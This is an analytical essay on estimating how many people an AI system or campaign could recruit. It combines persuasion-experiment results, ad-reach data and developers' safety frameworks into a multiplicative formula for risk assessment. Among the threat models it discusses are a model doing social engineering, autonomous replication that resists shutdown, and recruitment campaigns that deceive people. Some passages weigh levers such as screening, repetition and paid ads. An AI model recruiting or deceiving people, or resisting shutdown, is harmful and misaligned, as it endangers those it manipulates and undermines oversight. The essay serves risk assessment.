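# Estimating how many people an AI could recruit from the persuasion rates of single conversations

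## The question and the arithmetic it starts from

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold a conversation with a person and try to change what that person believes or does. Researchers measure this ability in experiments that compare people who have talked to a model with people who have not. Such an experiment describes the effect of one conversation on one person. Risk assessors, however, need to know how many people an AI system could get to act for it if it approached very many, went back to some of them and learned from the results. Estimating that number takes a short multiplication, and a persuasion experiment supplies only one of the terms.

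### Why an AI system might need people

Software cannot walk into a building or cast a vote. Whether that matters depends on the threat model, the step-by-step account of how a harm would come about. Several of the threat models that developers publish include steps that people carry out.

Some of these appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding which capabilities to test for severe harm. One entry, Long-range Autonomy, covers a model that carries out a long chain of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking a person into giving up information or access. The plan may need only one such person, who need not understand what they are helping with. OpenAI's highest threshold for biology includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, completes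 the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. A model that falls short of this still needs somebody to do the physical work. The entry on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. OpenAI does not mention human helpers in that definition, though a person who can sign a contract would plausibly make parts of it easier.

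In other threat models, a human runs the campaign and uses the AI to talk to people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, has a category called harmful manipulation that covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. Such plans involve a great many people, each of whom has to do only a little.

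An estimate of recruits is therefore meaningful only when compared with the number a given plan requires. Thirty helpers would make no difference to a national election, but they could be far more than enough for a plan that depends on one insider, provided the insider is among them.

### The terms

A *campaign* is a set of contacts that one AI system, or coordinated copies of it, makes with many people for one purpose. A *contact* is one attempt to reach one person, whether or not the person answers. A contact becomes a *conversation* when the person replies and an exchange follows. The *request* is what the AI asks the person to do, from signing a petition to giving sustained or risky help.

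A *recruit* is a person who agrees to the request and carries it out. People who were deceived about the sender or the purpose count as recruits, as do willing accomplices. The *acceptance probability* is the chance that a given person says yes to a given request in one contact. Among people who say yes, the *follow-through* is the share who carry out the request.

Researchers usually report the *average effect* instead, which is the difference in mean outcome between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group. In a typical study, by Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind (2026), the researchers recorded each participant's attitude, then randomly assigned participants to a comparison condition without AI or to one of two conditions with a model. The two model conditions differed in whether the steering was explicit. Afterwards, the researchers measured the attitude again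 and gave participants an opportunity to act. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the researchers can attribute a final difference to the conversation.

The average effect of a conversation differs from the number of people recruited, even when the outcome is an action. Suppose 5% of the control group sign a petition and 6% of those who talked to the model do. The average effect is one percentage point, but six in every hundred people who talked to the model signed, five of whom would probably have signed anyway. The persuasion rate corrects for this by counting only people who would not otherwise have acted. For a risky or illegal request, the average effect nearly equals the share of people who act, because almost nobody in a control group does such a thing unprompted. The difference is largest for the small requests that are easiest to test.

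### From contacts to recruits

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people contacted by the probability that each says yes. If a campaign contacts 1,000,000 people and 1% say yes, it has 10,000 recruits.

Two things go wrong here. The first concerns where the 1% comes from. An acceptance probability belongs to a contact, and a contact may go unanswered, whereas an experiment yields a rate per conversation, because its participants have already agreed to sit down and take part. Applying the experimental rate to everyone contacted assumes that everyone replies. The second error is to treat a yes as an action. A fuller estimate gives each of these steps its own term:

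recruits = people contacted × share who converse × share who accept × share who follow through

The table shows one worked example. Its inputs don't come from any study and only illustrate how the terms combine.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | – | 1,000,000 |
| Converse | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| Accept | 1% | 90 |
| Follow through | 30% | 27 |

The fuller estimate gives the campaign 27 recruits, or about one for every 37,000 contacts. The simple estimate gave 10,000, or one for every 100 contacts, which is about 370 times as many. Both calculations assume the model is equally persuasive. Most of the gap comes from the share of contacts who converse, which does not depend on how well the model argues.

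The formula assumes nothing about how persuasion works. It holds for any campaign that goes through its contacts once, provided each share is measured among people who got through the previous stage. An assessor can easily break this condition by taking the reply rate from mass email, the acceptance rate from paid volunteers and the follow-through rate from charity donors, in which case the product doesn't describe any actual group of people.

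A simple case illustrates the size of the resulting error. Suppose that 1% of the million would say yes if they got into a conversation, and that these 10,000 people are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, while the overall reply rate is still 0.9%. About 265 of the willing now end up in conversation instead of 90, the share who accept rises to 2.9%, and the campaign finishes with 79 recruits. The only change is that willing people are more likely to reply. They could also be less likely to reply than everyone else, for instance if most people who answer strangers do so to waste the stranger's time.

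Some threat models require one more term, the fraction of people who have a particular kind of access that the plan needs. If that fraction is one in a thousand, the 27 recruits include 0.027 suitable people on average, so the campaign has roughly a 3% chance of finding any. This assumes that access and willingness are unrelated. People in sensitive posts may have had training that makes them warier than average, which would make the chance smaller.

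The terms multiply, so their errors multiply too. If each of the three shares could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 1 to 729.

Five features of real campaigns move the estimate further, and several can move it in either direction:

- *Reach*, the number of people a campaign can bring into a conversation, pulls the estimate down when filters and indifference stop most messages, and pushes it up when people come to the system of their own accord, as the users of a popular chatbot do.
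- Uneven susceptibility leaves the expected number of acceptances unchanged if the campaign contacts people at random, but it can make a small experiment badly misleading, since the few people who account for most of the acceptances may be missing from the sample or over-represented in it.
- *Screening*, the use of early signals to decide whom to go on talking to, raises the yield of a limited number of long conversations and lowers the total whenever the signals lead the campaign to drop someone who would have agreed.
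- Repetition gives hesitant people further chances to agree, though it adds less than a fresh 1% each time, because those who have refused once are on average less willing than the group they started in.
- Reporting lowers the estimate, sometimes abruptly, since one person who alerts a platform or the police can end the campaign for everyone it has yet to contact.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

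The companies that build the most capable models publish frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Persuasion's place in these frameworks has been unsettled. In the 2023 beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The beta's top grade for persuasion, Critical, was the ability to "convince almost anyone to take action", as the blogger thezvi quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

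That grade covers only one term of the product formula, the share of people who accept, and sets the alarm threshold close to 100%. With the other inputs of the worked example unchanged, a model that persuaded everyone it talked to would gain 2,700 recruits. A model that persuaded one in a hundred would gain 27, which would be plenty under some threat models. A threshold on persuasive power alone can therefore miss a campaign that succeeds by talking to many people.

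OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria, but did not specify which one they fail. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. According to the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead addresses them through its Model Spec (the rulebook for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

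Critics noticed the removal at once. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter instead of a core risk. thezvi called the removal the one big change he was not willing to accept, and pointed out that persuasion was not even among the Research Categories, the capabilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track. Social engineering remained there, under Long-range Autonomy, so OpenAI still recognises persuasion as a step towards some other harm, which is the role recruitment plays in most of the threat models above.

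The subject returned because of the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyber offence, weapons threats and loss of control. OpenAI described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The company sets graded tiers of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

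The product formula partly supports that argument, because reply rates, follow-through and reporting depend on the actual campaign, and no test of a model before release can measure them. But a developer can monitor only the conversations that pass through its own systems, so the argument fails for a stolen model or one whose weights are public.

OpenAI may revise the policy again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it promised to develop the Preparedness Framework further, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion. *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework the company was applying.

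Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level remains in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts during its interactions with people, to a degree that could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to the campaign question than the old OpenAI grade, because a model can meet it without being able to persuade almost everyone. It also allows for more than a single exchange. However, the definition includes no number of people, and Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

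For a model that reached the level, the company recommends only moderately strict protection of the weights, the files needed to run a copy. It reasons that the harm would build up slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both points are persuasive for a campaign that needs hundreds of thousands of people, because it must run for a long time in front of many possible witnesses. They are less persuasive for a plan that needs a handful of recruits and can stop once it has them.

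## From a changed opinion to a person who acts

Experiments on AI persuasion come closest to measuring one term of the product formula, the share of people who accept. But most record opinions, and a ten-point shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of recruits. Experiments that record acts do give a number, but an assessor still has to decide which acts to count.

### The persuasion rate

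The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the *persuasion rate* in 2007, when they estimated how far the arrival of Fox News on American cable networks had moved votes. The rate is the share of people who act because of a message, among those who received it and would not have acted without it. If everyone in the treated group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, then

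persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

where each share is the proportion of the group that acts. Suppose that 12% of people act after a conversation with a model and 10% act without one. The average effect is two percentage points. But the conversation could only change the behaviour of the 90% who were not already going to act, so the persuasion rate is 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%. The correction grows with the control share. If 80% of people would have acted anyway, the same two points would give a persuasion rate of 10%.

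In field studies, many people in the treated group never see the message. In *Persuasion*, a review of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) therefore also divide the effect by the difference in exposure between the groups. In their example, mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, only 10% of the treated group receives a mailer, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

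An experiment in which every treated participant talks to the model needs no such correction. For a campaign, which does need it, the product formula already includes it as the share of people who converse. But a response rate per letter sent already counts everyone who threw the letter away, so multiplying it by a reply rate would count those people twice.

The formula also assumes that the conversation puts nobody off. If it wins over 30 people in 1,000 and loses 10 who would have acted, the formula gives 2.2%, a net gain of 20 among the 900 persuadable people, although 3.3% of them changed their behaviour. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, however, concludes that the usual measure often overstates the causal rate, which it defines as the probability that a person who would not have acted without the message acts with it. This can happen in field data when part of the control group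 has also seen the message. The control share is then higher than the share who would act with no message, which makes the denominator too small.

The persuasion rate of a message or medium can also vary. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate it for two sets of phone calls urging Americans to vote in the 2000 election, and get 20.4% in one group of cities and 4.5% in another. They warn that the rate depends on the quality of the message, the sender's incentives and what people believed beforehand.

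### Acts caused and acts obtained

In the first example, if 1,000 people have the conversation, 120 of them act, and 100 of those would have acted without it. The conversation *caused* 20 acts, while the campaign *obtained* 120. Political researchers can usually ignore the larger number because they want to know whether a message changed an outcome, and supporters who would have voted the same way anyway are not part of that change. Someone estimating recruits needs the larger number too, because a plan that requires 110 people to act has enough with 120, even though 100 of them needed no persuading.

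The right count depends on why people in the control group act. In the AI experiments described below, researchers make the same request to both groups, but only one group has the persuasive conversation. In such an experiment, the 100 people in the example would have acted because a researcher asked them to. Outside the experiment, the campaign makes the request. If nobody else would have made it, none of the 100 would have acted without the campaign, so the campaign caused all 120 acts, 100 by asking and 20 by persuading.

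DellaVigna and Gentzkow use this reasoning to set the share of people who would donate without an appeal at 0%, even for studies that had no unvisited control group, because people rarely give without a fundraiser. In one door-to-door campaign for a university centre in North Carolina, 10.8% of the sample gave money and 36.3% had been exposed to the appeal, so the persuasion rate was 29.7%. They therefore credit the fundraisers with every gift, including those from people who would have given to anyone who knocked.

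The opposite case arises when another organisation is already asking the same people for the same thing. The 100 would then have acted anyway, so the campaign caused only 20 acts. If the other request would have reached half of the 100, the campaign caused 70. The obtained count can still matter here, since a volunteer who would otherwise have helped a rival group is an additional volunteer for this one.

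The distinction also affects safeguards. Making the model no more persuasive than a neutral chat would remove 20 acts and leave 100, while stopping it from making the request would remove all 120. The persuasion rate is therefore suited to comparing models with each other or with a human. Estimating the size of a campaign requires the obtained share, minus what would have happened without any campaign.

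For dangerous requests, the two counts are nearly equal, but only if the control group is not asked to help. Some people might agree to a risky request without any persuasion. The AI could recruit them just by asking, but if the control group gets the same request, they are not counted as part of the model's persuasive effect.

### What conversations do to opinions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has supported three large studies of persuasion. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, using 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive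 conversation.

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version. The two versions were thought to be the same size but differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Size mattered less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points.

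Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 further conversations to build a scoring model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for open-source models, but only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8 for commercial models. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier dialogues produced no reliable gain.

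The result for the smallest of these open-source models may matter most for risk assessment. The model has eight billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop. The scoring method raised its effect from about six points to about nine, which matches or slightly exceeds the effect of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Strong persuasion on opinions therefore does not require a leading company's system, where the company could watch for misuse.

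Personalisation made little difference. The researchers gave models a participant's earlier rating and reasons, and in some conditions also nine demographic and political details. Across all methods, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Knowing a lot about someone seems to do little to help a model decide what to say to them about politics, though it could still help a campaign decide whom to approach.

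These figures are average shifts in opinion, not persuasion rates. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved a hundred and the rest didn't move. The two cases would have very different consequences for a campaign that needs a few committed people. Even if everyone who crossed the middle of the scale counted as converted, they wouldn't have had to do anything or give anything up to change their opinion.

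### Signatures and donations

The second AISI study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, without revealing that aim. People in the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling and then received the same request. To count as having signed, a participant had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website, agree to receive updates and submit the form.

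The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. These differences only set a minimum for the persuasion rate. If nobody in the control group had signed, a difference of 19.7 points would mean a rate of 19.7%. If 40% of the control group had signed, the rate would be 33%, and 597 of every 1,000 people who had the conversation would have signed, 197 of them because of it.

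Effects were smaller on acts that took more money or effort. Participants in the first experiment could give away part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and the conversation raised the share they gave by 4.9 percentage points. They could also click a screen up to 100 times, earning the organisation behind the petition three pence a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

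Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations which changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the smallest gain in signatures, 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies produced the largest gain, 23.7 points.

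These correlations don't prove that opinions and acts are unrelated. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, the interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Because the correlations compare strategies, they cannot show whether an individual whose opinion changed was more likely to sign. But they do undermine the assumption that ranking models by opinion change also ranks them by their effect on acts.

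An exploratory analysis offers one possible explanation, as effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and effects on signing among people who did. Conversations that lead to signatures may mostly be prompting people who already agree.

In the third study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The persuaders included crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models changed opinions more than every human group did. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human speed,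 its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from how much a model can write in the time available.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity. Relative to the control group, the model raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6.

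The 21.3% figure means that the average participant gave 21 pence more. It doesn't directly measure how many people gave, so it would be a mistake to use it as the acceptance share in the product formula. The gap between the model and the canvassers was 14.7 points measured in money, but only 6.0 points in the share of people who donated anything. The rest came from larger gifts among those who gave. Larger gifts raise a charity's total, but a campaign that needs ten people cannot make up for missing recruits with greater enthusiasm from the others.

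In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the number of people in each group who acted, which is enough to calculate persuasion rates. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The table compares a control group that read information cards with participants whose model was explicitly instructed to manipulate them. The shares and the last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

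| Act | Control group | After conversation | Average effect (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to sign a petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 6.7 | 10.1% |
| Donate part of a bonus to a non-profit | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 | 3.0% |
| Ask to consult a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.7% | 2.7 | 3.3% |
| Invest part of a bonus in a chosen fund | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 | 21.4% |
| Ask to consult a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.4% | 1.1 | 1.3% |
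| Give up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 | 1.5% |

Only the petition and investment results differ from the control group by more than chance could easily explain. For the donation, the odds ratio was 1.25 with an interval of 0.99 to 1.58, so the conversation may have had no effect. In every row, the total number of acts is several times the number the conversation caused. Of 1,000 people who talked to the model about a policy, 403 agreed to sign the petition, 67 of them because of the conversation.

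The cards in the control group were one-sided, so these rates measure what a conversation adds to something like a partisan leaflet. A comparison with no message at all would probably give higher rates. The petition also matched whatever view the participant held at the end, which was not always the view the model had argued for, so some signatures may have gone to the other side.

More manipulation did not reliably lead more people to act. When explicitly told to manipulate, the model used a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies on policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. The share of participants who agreed to sign was 40.3% with the instructions and 38.8% without them, a difference that Akbulut and colleagues did not find significant. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's output would therefore be a poor way to forecast how many people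 it could recruit.

### How long the effect lasts

If someone acts at the end of a conversation, it does not matter to the campaign if they lose interest the next day. But many requests are for something the person would do next month or keep doing, so they must still be willing later.

In the study of 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also invited back participants from the comparison with human experts, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

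About four and a half months later, the people in the Save the Children experiment received a new £1 bonus and again decided how much to donate. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a remaining effect. The interval for the difference between model and canvassers runs from 2.2 points in the canvassers' favour to 5.0 in the model's, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that one successful conversation makes someone a lasting donor.

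In an estimate of recruits, these figures belong in the follow-through term, which should shrink as the gap between agreeing and acting gets longer. The figures come from people whom the model did not contact again, but a campaign could follow up, as researchers did in a seven-day experiment modelled on online scams.

### Requests by cost and risk

The table below orders requests by what they require of the person and what they put at risk. The order is a judgement, and nobody has measured how far apart the rows are. The last column gives results from the three AISI studies.

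| Request | What the person stands to lose | Measured effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | Nothing | About 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale for strong models |
| Sign a petition by name | A minute and some privacy | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people sign |
| Give away part of a study bonus | At most £4 | 4.9 and 21.3 points more of the bonus |
| Give regularly from savings, or volunteer for months | Money or time the person would miss | None |
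| Break an employer's rules | A job or a reputation | None |
| Help with a crime or a dangerous act | Liberty or safety | None |

The rows after the third have no measured evidence. Even in the third row, participants gave away money they had only just received, which probably felt less like their own than their wages would. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts in the petition study as relatively undemanding and say that higher-stakes behaviour needs separate research. Evidence for the lower rows will be hard to get, because a direct test would mean getting people to harm themselves or others. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers cannot ethically induce real harm in an experiment, and they designed theirs around small stakes.

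People respond to the effort and risk they think a request involves. Someone who is deceived about what they are contributing to may therefore belong in a higher row than the consequences of the act would suggest. The measurements are a better guide to plans that depend on many people doing apparently harmless things than to plans that need a knowing accomplice.

The table also doesn't cover payment. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude payment and coercion from their definition of persuasion, and none of the models in these experiments could pay anyone to agree. A system with funds could pay people, and persuasion rates don't measure how they would respond to that.

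### Why a petition rate does not transfer

A persuasion rate depends on how many people are already close to acting. Suppose that willingness follows a bell curve and that people act when theirs exceeds a level set by the difficulty of the request. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the share who agreed to sign the petition rose from 33.6% to 40.3%, which corresponds to an increase in willingness of about 0.18 standard deviations. If only one person in 10,000 would accept a harder request after a neutral chat, the same increase in willingness would raise that share to about two in 10,000. The persuasion rate would then be roughly 0.01%, a thousandth of the petition's 10.1%.

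This calculation is only an illustration, because a bell curve is least reliable at its extremes and a small group of unusually willing people would change the answer. But it shows why the same rate can't be used for both requests. An assessor who applied the 10.1% from one request to the other would predict about 1,000 extra acts per 10,000 people, while the model predicts one.

The finding about prior supporters leads to the same conclusion. Many people already want less child poverty or better treatment of animals, and a conversation can prompt them to sign something. A request for unlawful help has few existing supporters. The setting probably helped too, because participants trusted a paid study they had volunteered for and made their decisions inside it. A stranger with a risky request would have to earn that trust. Participants were also paid to take part, so the results don't measure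 what it would take to get people to talk without payment.

Sustained help poses a different problem, because the person has to keep deciding to give it. The decay from 12.9 points to 1.9 suggests that the effect of a single conversation would mostly fade before a long task was finished. Commitment to a group or fear of exposure might keep a recruit helping after the change of opinion has faded, but these experiments tested neither.

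All this supports discounting the petition results somewhat, but doesn't establish by how much. One way to estimate the discount is to compare how often the same people accept smaller and larger requests. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, the persuasion rate drops from 10.1% for the petition to 3.0% for the donation, a factor of 3.4. Three more drops of that size would bring it below 0.1%. But the donation result is uncertain, and the order reverses in the finance experiments, where far more people put their bonus at risk than asked to see an adviser, presumably because they hoped to gain from the risk. How demanding a request seems is therefore an unreliable guide to how many people will accept it. Records of how often people have agreed to comparable requests from human recruiters would be a better basis for the estimate, if they included the refusals.

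An assessor can also calculate how large the discount would have to be for a plan to fail. The earlier worked example had 9,000 conversations and a follow-through of 30%. To yield one recruit on average, that campaign needs one acceptance in every 2,700 conversations, or 0.037%. The share of participants who agreed to sign Google DeepMind's petition was about 1,100 times higher, so the campaign would still yield about one recruit if people were a thousand times less likely to accept the real request. With an acceptance share of two in 10,000, as in the bell-curve example, it would yield about half a recruit on average. To yield 30 helpers, the same campaign would need an acceptance share of 1.1%, and it would fall short if the discount were more than about 36.

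## Reach: how many people can be brought into a conversation

Reach here means the number of people a campaign can bring into a conversation. The AI experiments described so far do not measure it. Advertisers use the word for everyone who sees an advertisement, which is a far larger number.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. If 10% of a population receives a message and 5% of those people accept it, the message persuades 0.5% of the population. In the product formula, the share of contacts who converse corresponds to receiving, and the share of those who then say yes corresponds to accepting.

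Paid experiments measure only acceptance, because their design removes the problem of getting people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited participants from Prolific, a website whose members take surveys for money. In one of their experiments, participants could not leave the page for the first 30 seconds, and final answers were missing for fewer than 3% of the people assigned to a chatbot. Keeping participants in the experiment is good practice for measuring acceptance, because if bored or hostile people left, those who stayed with the chatbot would no longer resemble the control group. But it also brings the share who converse close to 100%, regardless of how many people would converse outside the experiment.

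Outside an experiment, talking to a chatbot also takes more effort than watching an advertisement. People can see a television advertisement just by staying in the room, but they have to type to hold a conversation. Ben Tappin, who worked on the AISI study of 707 political positions, makes this point in his 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* Most studies use conversations of five to ten minutes, and he says the people willing to spend that long discussing politics with a persuasive AI may be a fraction of those who would watch a 15- or 30-second advertisement.

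### What advertisements bring in

Chen and colleagues measured both steps, starting with acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 participants. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human made no detectable difference. The second experiment compared a newer model with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies, and again the chatbot had no consistent advantage.

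To measure the receiving step, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk to a chatbot. One campaign offered people $1 and the other offered nothing. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | No payment | $1 for taking part |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Conversations with at least one statement from the person | 55 (0.38%) | 102 (1.24%) |
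| Conversations with at least two statements | – | 73 (0.88%) |
| Cost per conversation of at least one statement | $3.68 | $2.64 |

Most people ignored the advertisements, and most of those who responded did not talk to the chatbot. The campaign that offered no payment drew 650 clicks, but fewer than one in ten led to a conversation. In the campaign that paid participants, 248 people took the survey, and 59% said nothing to the chatbot. Payment seems to have tripled the share who conversed, but the two campaigns ran a month apart with different advertisements, so payment may not explain all of the difference.

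The 0.88% who made at least two statements is close to the 0.9% assumed in the earlier worked example. This rate is based on only 73 conversations, so the uncertainty from chance alone spans about 0.7% to 1.1%. An unknown sender would probably get a lower rate, because a university ran these advertisements, and Chen and colleagues point out that people tend to respond to universities more than to other survey sponsors.

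Chen and colleagues then scaled the result up. If 130 million American adults, roughly half the total, saw the paid advertisement, they would have about 1.1 million conversations of two or more statements. With a lasting effect of 5 points, those conversations would produce about 57,000 votes. The calculation assumes that everybody else would respond like the first 8,253 people. Advertising systems usually show ads first to the users most likely to respond, so the response rate would probably fall as the campaign spread.

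### The price of a changed mind

Dividing the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect gives the cost per persuaded voter. A conversation through Prolific costs about $2.39, or $48 per persuaded voter, compared with $53 for the paid Meta campaign and $74 for the unpaid one. Prolific is the cheapest source but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 voters. Even that estimate is generous, because it counts anyone who gave a different answer to a survey question as a persuaded voter.

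Chen and colleagues estimate that conventional advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. They assume that a thousand views cost $50 and that one viewer in 2,000 changes their mind. The second assumption matters more. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would retain 100% of its effect.

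They describe the exercise as setting bounds and acknowledge that it may favor the chatbot. When they compared transcripts, they found Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The next table shows how much the comparison depends on the two percentages. The first row is their calculation, and the others repeat it with the experts' median.

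| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |

The last row may overstate the cost of persuasion by chatbot, because the experts were asked only about video advertisements. Somebody who has clicked on an invitation and typed a reply is probably paying more attention than somebody waiting for a video to start, so a conversation could keep more than 14% of its effect. But advertisements are still far cheaper in the second row, where the chatbot keeps its full effect. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their survey effect. The published comparison of $48–74 with $100 is therefore poor evidence that AI has made persuasion cheaper,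 though it supports the researchers' main conclusion that chatbots had no large advantage over existing methods.

Newer models are more persuasive, which could lower these costs somewhat. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect were also 50% larger, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by a third, and the range in the last row would become roughly $230–350, still well above $7.

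For estimating recruits, the cost per conversation is more useful than the cost per vote. At the rates of the paid Meta campaign, showing the advertisement to a million people would cost about $32,000 and produce about 8,800 conversations, nearly as many as in the worked example. With that example's made-up shares for acceptance and follow-through, the campaign would spend about $1,200 on advertising per recruit. That would be an expensive way to win an election, but someone who needs only a few recruits could afford it.

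### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. In the September essay *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that recent models can change minds and raise money in experiments, but argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing their view once you have it is harder still. He therefore expects such bottlenecks to limit what persuasive AI can do for the foreseeable future.

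The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The figures above fit this pattern. On the tuition question, the newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of the campaign video. The share of people who converse ranges from 0.38% for the unpaid Meta advertisement to nearly 100% in a paid survey, a factor of more than 250.

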